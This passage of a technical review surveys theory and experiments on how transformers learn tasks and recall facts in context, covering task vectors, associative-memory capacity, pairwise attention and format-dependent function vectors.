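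Yan and colleagues found a similar overall pattern across 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, though Gemma-3-4B was an exception. They gave the models familiar word tasks, such as finding opposites, and variants that changed the word or the answer in an unnatural way. As the number of demonstrations grew, hidden states for the familiar tasks moved closer to the matching task vector, while those for the variants stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. This evidence is observational because the researchers did not intervene on the models.

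The task-vector account also has limits in small models. When Yan and colleagues hid a long string of balanced brackets among random tokens, the hidden state depended on the whole sequence of brackets seen so far. It never became a compact summary of the task, so their definition of a task vector did not apply.

### A small subspace in Llama

If tasks are recombinations of a few learned directions, a small part of a model's hidden state should be enough to convey them. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study linear regression in $d$ dimensions, with tasks that vary along only $r$ of them. They analyse ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, as a stand-in for a transformer. The main error in estimating the task depends on $r$ rather than $d$, with a separate term for leakage from the other directions.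 Here the coefficients of a new task can have any sign, but the theorem covers ridge regression and not the training of a transformer.

Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 demonstrations from 34 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals. They also ran corrupted versions, for example with shuffled answers. Then they copied parts of the hidden state at the query from the clean run into the corrupted run, at layer 30 of 32.

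| What they copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The full state, 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The concept subspace, 73 dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else, 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Clean prompts gave 66.0%. In another test, the researchers inserted the state for a different relation. When they used only the learned subspace, the model followed that relation 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, both close to the 2.5% with no intervention.

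It is less clear that the subspace represents the *task*. Tang and colleagues found it by looking near the end of the network for directions in the hidden state that varied with the output vectors of the correct answers. They also copied states between runs with the same query, so for a question about France, the 73 dimensions might encode "Paris" rather than "capital of". Copying the subspace from a prompt about a different country, as in the transplant test of Hendel and colleagues, would help distinguish the two.

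## Recalling facts stored in the weights

The vector arithmetic of Bu and colleagues requires a regular offset between words and answers, which many facts lack. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The demonstrations show which fact about Curie to look up, but a model can answer "Poland" only if its weights already contain that fact.

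### A weight matrix as a memory

An *associative memory* returns a stored item when given its key. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how much a single matrix can hold in this way. Give each key $x$ a vector $e_x$ of length 1 and each answer $y$ a vector $u_y$ of length 1. If $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, define

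$$
W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .
$$

Multiplying this matrix by a key gives

$$
W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} u_{f(x')}\,(e_{x'}^\top e_x),
$$

which is the correct answer plus interference from the other facts. If the keys are all at right angles, the interference vanishes, but $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ such keys. Random keys overlap slightly. Each of the other $N-1$ facts then typically changes an answer's score by about $1/d$ in one direction or the other, which adds up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The correct answer has a score of about 1, so it stays on top until $N$ gets close to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Since $W$ has $d^2$ entries, it can hold roughly one fact per weight.

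This result requires each key to have its own answer. An MLP with $m$ hidden neurons can also serve as a memory, with capacity proportional to $md$, which is again roughly the number of its weights.

A fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" has two keys, a subject and a relation. In Nichani and colleagues' task, both appear among random filler tokens, and the model must output the answer. There are no demonstrations, and the sentence names the relation outright. The paper gives two constructions that solve the task perfectly:

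- With attention alone, the value matrices turn "France" into the sum of all answers about France, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. Only "Paris" is in both sums, so it gets the highest score.
- With an MLP, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the MLP looks up the answer for this sum.

In either case, the part of the network that stores the facts needs a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts. A separate lower bound shows that no model can recall the facts with far fewer bits. In small transformers trained on the task, the number of facts learned grew linearly with the total number of weights.

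### The relation comes before the subject

Nichani and colleagues also follow the training of a simplified model with linear attention, a separate dimension for every token, and small positive initial weights. They prove that gradient flow brings the loss as close to zero as desired and that, under certain conditions, the model learns the relations first.

Suppose there are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, each relation has at most $D$ possible answers, and every combination of subject and relation is equally common. The theorem requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$ and a similarly large number of filler tokens. In the first part of training, only the weights for the relations grow, and the weights for the subjects stay close to zero. At some point in this phase, the model's probabilities nearly match how often each answer occurs with the given relation, whatever the subject. If asked for the capital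 of France, the model would name a random capital. The paper calls this a form of hallucination because the answer is plausible but wrong.

The main reason is that a particular relation appears more often in training (one sentence in $R$) than a particular subject (one in $S$). The output also multiplies an attention weight by a value weight, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other, which widens an early lead.

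In a simulation with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss stalled at about $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing among eight answers, and later fell to zero. This setup is well outside the theorem's conditions, which would require at least 128 subjects. A softmax head with random embeddings had a similar plateau, so the order of learning seems to hold under broader conditions than the proof assumes.

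### Inferring the relation from demonstrations

Huang and colleagues take the relation out of the prompt, so that the model has to infer it. They illustrate the task with a small set of facts:

| Person | Born in | Worked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |
| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

The prompt "Jack Boston Alice New York Bob" is about birthplaces, so the answer is Chicago. If we swap the two cities, the prompt contains exactly the same words but is about workplaces, so the answer is San Francisco.

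The formal version, called *in-context factual recall*, has $n$ subjects and $n$ answers, and each relation pairs every subject with a different answer. A prompt consists of $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, s_3$, followed by an end marker. The theorems assume that no two relations agree on both demonstrations.

The facts are in an MLP whose weights the researchers set by hand and keep fixed. Given the sum of the vectors for any two parts of a fact, this MLP returns the third. For example, it can find an answer from a subject and a relation, or a relation from a subject and an answer. It has three hidden neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, and it squares their inputs instead of applying ReLU. The neuron for the pair Jack and Boston outputs $(1+1)^2 = 4$ if both are present and 1 if only one is, so a matching pair counts for more than two separate words.

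The model has one attention head and answers in two steps, a simple form of *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate results. It first outputs the relation, "born in". During training, the correct relation is the target for this step. The relation then becomes the last token of the prompt, so the residual stream carries it forward. Attention only has to add "Bob", and the MLP can look up "Chicago". The relation acts as a task vector here, but it is a token in the text rather than a hidden activation.

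Training changes only 13 numbers, the attention scores for the six positions in the first step and the seven in the second. How much attention a token gets depends on its position, not on which word it is.

### Why the demonstrations need unequal attention

It might seem natural to attend equally to both demonstrations, but then the model can't tell which city belongs to which person. Let $v_1, \dots, v_6$ be the attention on the six positions. In the first step, the MLP gives the correct relation the score

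$$
(v_1+v_2)^2 + (v_3+v_4)^2 + v_5^2 .
$$

The *confusing* relation swaps the two answers, as "worked in" does for Jack and Alice. Its score is

$$
(v_1+v_4)^2 + (v_2+v_3)^2 + v_5^2 .
$$

The correct relation is ahead by $2(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4)$, which is zero if both demonstrations get the same attention.

Three subjects and three answers allow only six relations: the correct one, the confusing one and four *mismatched* ones, which give the query subject $s_3$ one of the answers already in the prompt. The table shows the results of Huang and colleagues' formulas for four attention patterns.

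| Attention on $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, s_3$, end | Correct | Confusing | Best mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 0 | **0.56** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ignoring the second demonstration doesn't work either, because the first one fits two relations. The model has to use both demonstrations but give one more weight. For a fixed total weight on each pair, splitting it equally within the pair maximizes the gap between the correct relation and the confusing one. Huang and colleagues call this pattern *pairwise attention*.

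Gradient descent finds it in two stages. Attention starts out even, as in the first row. In the first stage, the attention on the query subject and the end marker falls away, which rules out the mismatched relations and leads to the second row. The loss is symmetric in the two demonstrations, so gradient descent always changes their weights by the same amount. The weights stay equal, and gradient descent stops at a saddle point.

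The second stage begins when a tiny random change to the weights gives one demonstration slightly more attention than the other. Gradient descent then widens the difference, so the random change determines which demonstration ends up with more attention.

Theorem 2 states that, in the three-subject case, training converges with high probability to a global minimum at which the attention is $(a, a, \tfrac12 - a, \tfrac12 - a, 0, 0)$ for some $a \ne \tfrac14$. This result requires a low *temperature* $T$, the number by which the model divides its scores before the softmax. The gap of 0.06 in the third row would barely affect the probabilities at $T = 1$, but at $T = 0.01$ it makes the correct relation about 260 times as likely as either of the two relations with the next-highest scores.

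### How few examples are enough

Theorem 1 applies to any number of subjects, provided there are at least three. It assumes that a constant fraction of prompts have a confusing relation and a constant fraction have a mismatched one, since the task is easier without such prompts. The temperature must be at most $C_1/\log n$ for some constant $C_1$. Training consists of one large gradient step, a small random change and then at least $\frac{C_2}{T}\log\frac1T$ smaller steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final answers are then at least 99% accurate over all prompts of this kind.

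The required number of training prompts is polynomial in $1/T$, up to factors of $\log(1/\delta)$. If $T$ is about $1/\log n$, this number is *polylogarithmic* in $n$, so it grows like a power of $\log n$. It is also polylogarithmic in the number of facts. Two demonstrations determine the relation, so there are at most $n(n-1)$ relations and fewer than $n^3$ facts, and the logarithm of $n^3$ is $3\log n$. Going from a million facts to a trillion only doubles the logarithm.

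This figure is less surprising because training adjusts only 13 numbers and leaves the facts alone. It measures what it takes to learn to use a memory that can already output the relation between Jack and Boston. The general theorem doesn't guarantee exact pairwise attention. At such a low temperature, a slight preference for one demonstration is enough, so the attention can stay fairly close to even.

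Without the relation as an intermediate target, the three-subject model has to name the answer in its first step, and its accuracy cannot exceed 1/3, however it distributes its attention. The MLP needs a relation to find an answer, but its input does not contain one yet, so all three answers get the same score. This limit applies to one layer with this particular memory. A deeper transformer could in principle identify the relation in one layer and use it in the next.

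In Huang and colleagues' experiments with the hand-built memory, eight training prompts were often enough for the model to name the relation with high accuracy. The second step had perfect accuracy in every run. With 8 subjects and 64 random relations, attention was pairwise, meaning it was equal within each demonstration but differed across demonstrations. The same pattern appeared with three demonstrations and 512 relations.

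The researchers also replaced the hand-built memory with a trained one. They first trained the whole model to fill in the missing part of a three-part fact given the other two, then froze the MLP and trained the full attention matrix on prompts. Pairwise attention emerged here too, so it doesn't depend on hand-set weights. But this pretraining still trains the model to name a relation from a subject and an answer, which is the lookup that the first step requires.

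### From encyclopedia entries to bare pairs

Pretraining text doesn't usually train a model to name relations. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) uses data more like short encyclopedia entries. The data has 256 subjects, which could be landmarks, and 8 types of attribute, such as the country or the year of construction. Each entry covers one subject in five passages. On average, four of the passages give an attribute and the rest are filler. The subject and each attribute are separated by 80 grammar tokens, generated by a Markov chain that depends on the attribute type. These tokens together therefore reveal what type of attribute comes next, although no single token names it.

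A transformer with two layers and one head per layer learned these entries well. It first learned to predict the right type of attribute and later the exact attribute, much as in Nichani and colleagues' theorem. But when the researchers tested it on bare pairs, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the correct next word is "Greece", its accuracy was close to zero.

Vasudeva and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the model on bare pairs about 128 of the subjects, after which it also answered queries about the other 128. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about those other subjects, so the model must have drawn on what it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on prompts with one to five grammar tokens in each pair also worked, and needed a similar number of subjects. Passages this short don't reliably identify the attribute type, so the model has to rely on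 the other answers in the prompt.

The fine-tuned model also formed task vectors. The outputs of its second attention layer at the query clustered by attribute type, and the clusters became tighter with more demonstrations before levelling off. To test whether these representations mattered, the researchers averaged them over many prompts of each type, which gave a vector $v_\ell$ for type $\ell$. They then replaced the layer's output with the blend

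$$
(1-\beta)\,v_\ell + \beta\, v_{\ell'} .
$$

As $\beta$ increased, the model's predictions shifted from type $\ell$ to type $\ell'$. Averaging over prompts with different queries makes it unlikely that the vector encodes only one particular answer. Tang and colleagues' experiment on Llama left that possibility open.

The pretraining data affected the strength of these vectors. When the data used more distinct wording for different attribute types, the clusters were tighter and a smaller $\beta$ was enough to change the prediction. Accuracy was similar when the wording was less distinct.

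### A construction with two heads

Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a one-layer model without an MLP to explain the change. Every token has its own dimension, and each passage contains a relation token that names the attribute type. Two attention heads produce the answer, and a third handles the grammar.

The relation head attends to the relation token and adds up all attributes of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and subtracts every attribute that the subject doesn't have. The scores for the Parthenon's country are as follows.

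| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the Parthenon | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Country of the Colosseum | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Year of the Parthenon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of the Colosseum | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Bare pairs have no relation token, so in the construction for these prompts the relation head attends to the answers in the demonstrations instead. It maps each answer to all attributes of the same type. For example, it maps both "Canada" and "Italy" to every country. The subject head now attends only to the last subject, and its value matrix, which contains the facts, stays the same.

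This is simpler than pairwise attention because each attribute belongs to only one type. "Italy" is always a country, so the model can identify the task from the answers alone. In Huang and colleagues' example, "New York" could be a birthplace or a workplace, so the model must also consider the person it is paired with.

The construction also suggests why fine-tuning on half the subjects can be enough. The relation head has to be trained on every attribute but not on every landmark, because many landmarks are in the same country. In experiments with a fixed number of fine-tuning subjects, accuracy on the remaining subjects rose with the number of different attributes in the data.

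Vasudeva and colleagues' theorem covers one or two gradient steps from the weights of the first construction, averaged over all bare-pair prompts about the fine-tuning subjects. The subject head's value matrix stays frozen. The theorem assumes short prompts, many more subjects than attributes of each type, and fine-tuning data that include every attribute. In the limit of perfectly sharp attention, the updated model answers every prompt correctly, including prompts about subjects it was not fine-tuned on.

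The relation head's attention weights initially have zero gradient because its value matrix responds only to relation tokens, and there are none. The first training step changes the value matrix, which begins to link attributes of the same type. Attending to the answers then starts to reduce the loss, so the second step shifts attention towards them.

The theorem does not show that pretraining reaches its starting point. When the researchers trained such a model, two of its heads closely matched the construction. Other random seeds could produce a different mechanism, in which the subject head boosts the right attributes instead of suppressing the wrong ones. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the heads matched the construction less well, and fine-tuning carried over less well to other subjects.

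### Do explicit task tokens help?

Bu et al. and Vasudeva et al. seem to reach nearly opposite conclusions about training data. Bu et al. find that training on question-answer sentences that name the task produces a clean task vector and an arbitrarily small error on word-label prompts, while training on prompts leaves a constant error. Vasudeva et al. find that a model trained on text that reveals the task fails on bare pairs, while a model trained on the pairs themselves succeeds.

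One possible explanation is that the training cue is still present at test time in one model and absent in the other. In Bu and colleagues' model, the token for "capital" is the task direction $a$ plus noise, and the token for "Tokyo" is $a - b$. A value matrix that has learned to amplify $a$ in "capital" will also amplify it in "Tokyo" and "Paris", so the cue remains when the word "capital" is left out.

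In Vasudeva and colleagues' one-layer model, a relation token shares no direction with any attribute. Without relation tokens, the relation head's output is exactly zero, and the proof of their theorem relies on this. Every attribute then gets a negative score and all other tokens score zero, so if we ignore the grammar head, the model's top choice isn't an attribute. This fits the larger model's near-zero accuracy.

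So the explanation holds up but is incomplete. Suppose we repaired only the relation head, so that it brought up all countries for a prompt with five demonstrations. The subject head would still attend equally to all six landmarks, because each pretraining passage had only one subject and never required it to select among several. If the six landmarks were in different countries, each country would score $1 - \tfrac56 = \tfrac16$, and the model could not single out the correct one. Bu and colleagues' model avoids this problem because its residual stream always carries the query to the output.

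The shared cue also doesn't explain why training on prompts fails in Bu and colleagues' model but works in Vasudeva and colleagues'. The outcome depends partly on which information shares a token. In Bu and colleagues' model, the token for Tokyo contains both $a$ and $b$, so attention cannot pick up one without the other, and training on prompts leads the value matrix to amplify some of the within-task directions too. In Vasudeva and colleagues' theorem, the relation head also picks up unwanted links between particular subjects and their attributes, but these links respond only to subject tokens, which the head learns to ignore. The theorem also averages over all possible prompts, whereas Bu and colleagues train on a finite sample, in which some combinations of words occur more often than others.

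All three models of in-context recall need a link from the demonstrated answers to the task. Bu and colleagues build this link into the embeddings and Huang and colleagues build it into the memory, while Vasudeva and colleagues' model has to learn it in fine-tuning. One could test this account by giving each attribute in Vasudeva and colleagues' one-layer model a component along its relation token and repeating the pretraining. The model should then respond to bare pairs about countries with a country, though often the wrong one, without fine-tuning.

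## Premises about embeddings and prompts

The theorems about task vectors depend on assumptions about words and prompts. Bu and colleagues make all seven of the assumptions below in their 2025 model. Their result depends heavily on some of these, but could probably do without others, which look like conveniences.

### The directions are orthogonal

In Bu and colleagues' model, the task directions, within-task directions and filler directions are all orthogonal to one another. This lets the proof split the training of large matrices into many one-dimensional problems. The proof tracks how strongly $W_V$ amplifies each $a_k$ and how much a shared $a_k$ raises the attention score between a query and a key, and shows that most other quantities barely change. If the directions overlapped, every update along one of them would also have a component along the others.

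Exact orthogonality also requires $2K + K'$ dimensions for $K$ tasks and $K'$ fillers. The simulations needed only 104 of their 3,000 dimensions, but a model with 4,096 dimensions could not give each of 100,000 tokens its own orthogonal direction.

Bu and colleagues cite Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, as evidence that language models represent general and specific concepts in approximately orthogonal directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method works only for single-token concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear near one another. It predicts that the main axes of variation among word vectors separate broad categories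 first and narrower ones later, and it finds this pattern in both Word2Vec and large language models. The hierarchy it describes does not require exactly orthogonal directions.

A rough calculation suggests that small overlaps between task directions would do little harm after training. Suppose the directions are random, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ between any two, and $W_V$ amplifies all $K$ of them equally. Then $W_V$ maps $a_k$ to $a_k$ plus leakage into the other tasks with a total length of about $\sqrt{K/d}$. For 1,000 tasks in 4,096 dimensions, the leakage is about half as long as the signal, but it is spread over 999 directions, and the normalised output still has a cosine of about 0.9 with $a_k$. It is harder to determine whether gradient descent would reach such a matrix.

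*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a simpler task. The model receives $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$. An extra "trigger" vector marks one of them, and the model must output that token's label. Each token has a different label. The embeddings are random vectors in $d < V$ dimensions, so they overlap. Training uses $N$ examples and takes three gradient steps, first on the value matrix, then on attention, and then on the value matrix again.

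Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, accuracy approaches 100% as $V$ grows if the model has enough weights to store the labels and, up to logarithmic factors,

$$
\frac{1}{VL^2} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{N\sqrt{L}\,d\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{Nd\sqrt{m}} .
$$

The left side measures how strongly the attention weights point towards the trigger. On the right are three sources of error: random error in the gradient, a bias that arises because the token vectors don't average to zero, and noise from the random first layer of an MLP with $m$ neurons. Without an MLP, the last term disappears and the condition on the number of weights in the value matrix becomes

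$$
d^2 \;\gtrsim\; \max\left\{V,\ \frac{V^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{N^{4/3}}\right\}.
$$

The first term is the storage limit, the same as in Nichani and colleagues' constructions. The second term arises from having to learn from limited data.

| Sequence length | Training examples | Weights needed, in theory | Weights needed, in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $\sqrt V$ | About $V\log V$ | $V$ | Close to $V$ |
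| About $V$ | About $V\log V$ | $V^2$ | $V^{2.02}$ |
| About $V$ | About $V^{1.5}$ | $V^{1.33}$ | $V^{1.42}$ |

Overlapping embeddings save a lot of space when sequences are short. In the second row they save nothing, since $d^2 \approx V^2$ means $d \approx V$, which is enough room for orthogonal embeddings. With longer training (16 passes over the data with the Adam optimiser), the number of weights needed fell close to the storage limit.

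This relaxes the orthogonality assumption for recall but not for task vectors, because Vural and colleagues' model has only one mapping to learn and so has no task directions to distinguish.

### The embeddings are fixed and already organised

In Bu and colleagues' model, the embeddings stay fixed during training and already give all the answers to one task a common direction. The theorem therefore explains how a transformer learns to retrieve a task direction but not where the direction comes from. Bu and colleagues regard the embeddings as the product of earlier pretraining. They acknowledge that in practice word vectors keep changing during training, and suggest that this change and the ability to retrieve facts may reinforce each other.

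*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the embeddings are also trained. There are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different answer from a pool shared by all relations. The prompt names a subject and a relation, with no demonstrations.

Their Theorem 4.1 constructs a one-layer transformer that recalls all $NR$ facts with embeddings of only $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions and an MLP of width $O(R\log N)$. Each subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ blocks, each encoding the answer for one relation. The MLP passes on the block for the relation in the prompt and sets the others to zero. This construction stores the facts in the embeddings rather than in the MLP, and it doesn't reduce the total number of parameters much because there are $N$ such embeddings.

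The theorem only constructs a solution, but training led to similar ones. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the model needed 128 dimensions for perfect recall when it could learn its embeddings, and 512 when the researchers froze them at random values. For each relation, a linear map could read the answer from a learned subject embedding almost perfectly. In another experiment, the researchers froze the trained network and used these maps to write new random facts into the subject embeddings. The network recalled many of the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned to select answers rather than store them.

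The two kinds of memory also fail differently. Partway through training, the output of Nichani and colleagues' model depends on the relation but not the subject, so it names a random capital. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small (24 to 48 dimensions), 78–84% of the errors were answers for the right subject but the wrong relation, such as Marie Curie's workplace instead of her birthplace. At about 57% accuracy, these mix-ups made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones.

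The learned embeddings resemble those that Bu and colleagues assume, in which "China" shares one component with "Beijing" and another with "Panda". Training can evidently produce these shared components, even for random facts. It is less clear that training produces the other part of the assumed structure, a direction $a_k$ common to all answers of a task. In Ravfogel and colleagues' model, every relation draws its answers from the same tokens, so no fixed component of an answer could identify its relation.

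### Every word has a small task component

Bu and colleagues write a word as $x_a a_k + s\,b_k$ with $x_a = 0.1$, and describe the first term as an anchor that guides the model to the task. Their evidence is plots of GPT-2 Medium, which cover only two tasks.

What would break if $x_a$ were zero? The final addition would still work. The query "China" would be $b$, and adding $a$ would give exactly $a+b$, which is "Beijing". The difficulty lies in attention. In a question, the score of the task token $a_k$ is

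$$
(W_K a_k)^\top W_Q\,(x_a a_k + s\,b_k) = x_a G + s H,
$$

where $G = (W_K a_k)^\top W_Q a_k$ and $H = (W_K a_k)^\top W_Q b_k$. In the proof, training increases $G$, which raises the score for both words of the task. With $x_a = 0$, only $sH$ remains, and it has opposite signs for China ($s=+1$) and Japan ($s=-1$). Anything that drew China's attention to the token "capital" would push Japan's attention away from it by the same amount. As both words are equally common in training, attention would have no consistent reason to change in either direction.

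Setting $x_a$ to zero removes a step of the proof, but a task vector might still form. Even if attention stayed uniform, the task token would be part of the average, $W_V$ could amplify it relative to the fillers, and normalisation would restore its length. A simulation could check whether this happens.

A small anchor also requires a large $G$. With 29 fillers, the task token needs a score about $\log 29 \approx 3.4$ higher than each filler's to receive half of the attention. If $x_a = 0.1$ and the other terms are negligible, $G$ has to reach about 34.

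### One token in each question is the task direction

In Bu and colleagues' model, the question-answer sentences identify the task with a token equal to $a_k$ plus noise, and no token before the query word contains $b_k$. Training on these sentences therefore yields a clean task vector, whereas training on prompts makes $W_V$ amplify some within-task directions about as much as the task directions. In the simulations, the test error fell to zero with question-answer sentences but stayed at about 0.2 with prompts, even when training ran for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000.

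Bu and colleagues cite experiments in which question-answer data helped language models retrieve facts. These support the choice of training data but don't show that any one token carries the task direction. A person can also ask for a capital without using the word "capital", for example by asking where a country's government sits.

The token doesn't have to equal $a_k$ exactly, however. Let its embedding be a unit vector $t$ that has a cosine of $c$ with $a_k$ and is orthogonal to $b_k$. Training on questions should teach the value matrix to turn $t$ into $a_k$, so that roughly $W_V \approx g\, a_k t^\top$ for some gain $g$. Applied to an answer in a word-label prompt, this matrix gives

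$$
W_V (a_k \pm b_k) \approx g\,c\,a_k .
$$

Normalisation then sets the length to 1. Any clearly positive $c$ would be enough, as long as $g\,c$ is large compared with what remains of the random initial weights. At $c = 0$ the output vanishes. This is essentially what happens in Vasudeva and colleagues' one-layer model, where the relation token has nothing in common with the answers and pretraining alone does not prepare the model for bare pairs. The result therefore depends on whether the word "capital" and the names of capitals overlap in a model's embedding space, which researchers can measure.

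### Words and answers are single tokens

The loss in Bu and colleagues' model covers only one prediction, and each possible answer is a single dictionary entry. They list this as a limitation, since real facts often take several tokens.

The mechanism would fail for answers longer than one token. Suppose the answer is "San Francisco" and the model has already produced "San". The residual stream at the last token now carries "San" instead of the query, and adding the task direction to it would not give "Francisco". To continue, the model would have to retrieve the query from earlier in the prompt, but an attention layer that has learned to pick up only task directions discards the query.

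Xiong and colleagues found that the effect of demonstrations can extend to the positions where a model writes its answer. Their method replays this effect at every position of a prompt that has no demonstrations. When they stopped replaying it at the answer positions in Qwen3 4B, accuracy fell from 17% to 2% at removing duplicates from a sequence, and from 39% to 18% at reversing a sequence. Accuracy at translating words barely changed (67% to 66%).

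Names with several tokens are also a problem on the input side, because no single embedding represents the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for facts at the last token of each subject's name in five pretrained language models. They scored a linear map by the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the first token of the right answer. For facts about people, this score rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer, and the best layers were usually 50–80% of the way through the network. Much of the structure that the theory places in the embeddings therefore seems to develop in the middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* takes a similar approach, mapping the representation of a name like "Babe Ruth" in one layer to the representation of a broader category, such as "baseball player", in a later layer. Both studies use models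 that are already trained, so the theorems about training still cover only single tokens.

### One added vector is enough

In Bu and colleagues' model, adding one vector to the query is enough to complete the task. Dong and colleagues offer the best-developed theory of when one vector is not enough. They conjecture that an inserted task vector works like a single demonstration made by combining the original ones.

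In the linear transformers they analyse, a single demonstration can convey only a rank-one map, whose outputs are all multiples of the same vector.

Prompts with and without arrow tokens led to the same loss, so the task vectors at the arrow tokens don't help the linear model to predict. Dong and colleagues prove that these vectors do help when training randomly drops tokens, because they then act as spare copies of the demonstrations.

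To test the conjecture, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses, in prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". A rank-one matrix $W$ can't map in both directions in general. If $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then $x$ and $y$ both lie on the line that $W$ maps onto, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$, which is copying, or $y = -x$.

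The table shows accuracies for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Task vector, first direction | Task vector, reverse direction | Task vector, both mixed | In-context learning, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense and gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Adjectives and their opposites | – | – | 73% | 83% |
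| Copying letters | – | – | 98% | 100% |

The pattern fits the prediction well, including the two exceptions if we think of opposites as $y = -x$. But taken literally, the rank-one limit is too strict, because it would also prevent a task vector from turning "a", "b" and "c" into three different capital letters, which the model does with 91% accuracy. Other parts of the network must supply the information about each letter. The mixed tasks could then fail for the simpler reason that the vector blends "make it upper case" with "make it lower case". This would explain why the model often produced the right letter in the wrong case.

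The result for opposites is also hard to explain by vector addition. A fixed offset that leads from each word to its opposite and back must be zero, as Feucht and colleagues' argument shows, yet the task vector achieved 73%. One vector can evidently convey a task without performing it through a single addition, because the layers after the insertion can use the vector in other ways.

Xiong and colleagues provide more evidence that addition alone is too simple an account of what demonstrations do. On Qwen3 4B, they replayed the two effects of demonstrations (adding a vector and shrinking the rest of a head's output), together and separately, at the positions of the fixed prompt template. With both effects, the model translated 67% of words correctly and converted every test item to upper case. With either effect alone, even refitted to work as well as possible, the model scored zero on both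 tasks.

In the same model, the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues still translated 44% of words correctly. Their method overwrites the old activation, which is equivalent to scaling it to zero. Bu and colleagues' model has no equivalent step, because the query always reaches the output without being scaled down.

### The task vector is the same in every format

The main result of Bu and colleagues requires questions and word-label prompts to contain the same task direction.

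In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors in four Llama and Qwen models are independent of prompt format. Each of the seven tasks, such as finding opposites and forming plurals, appeared as open-ended pairs in English, open-ended pairs involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But in Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different tasks within the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

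The format also affected what the vectors did. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of English–French translation and ended with "salty", which the model tended to translate. Adding a function vector for opposites, extracted from English pairs, raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The opposites vector from French prompts mostly raised the probability of the first syllables of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

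Opiełka and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever the task was the same, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a *concept vector*, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. In each model, at most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors. But concept vectors had little effect on prompts without demonstrations, so they could strengthen a task already in the prompt but not introduce one.

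Opiełka and colleagues conclude that Bu and colleagues' model is incomplete. They propose a separate task vector for each combination of task and format, and suggest that training would produce several format-specific solutions instead of one.

The measurements allow a milder reading. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a task part $t$ and a format part $p$, and that different parts are orthogonal. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine of $\|p\|^2/(\|t\|^2+\|p\|^2)$, and the same task in two formats has a cosine of $\|t\|^2/(\|t\|^2+\|p\|^2)$. These add up to 1, so if the first is 0.90, the second is 0.10. The same task's vectors in two formats are then nearly orthogonal, even though their task part is identical.

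A large format part would still cause errors in Bu and colleagues' model. After normalisation, a vector with these proportions has a component of only $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ along the task direction. In the example of China and Beijing, the model answers "Beijing" only if this component is at least 0.37, so it would repeat "China" instead.

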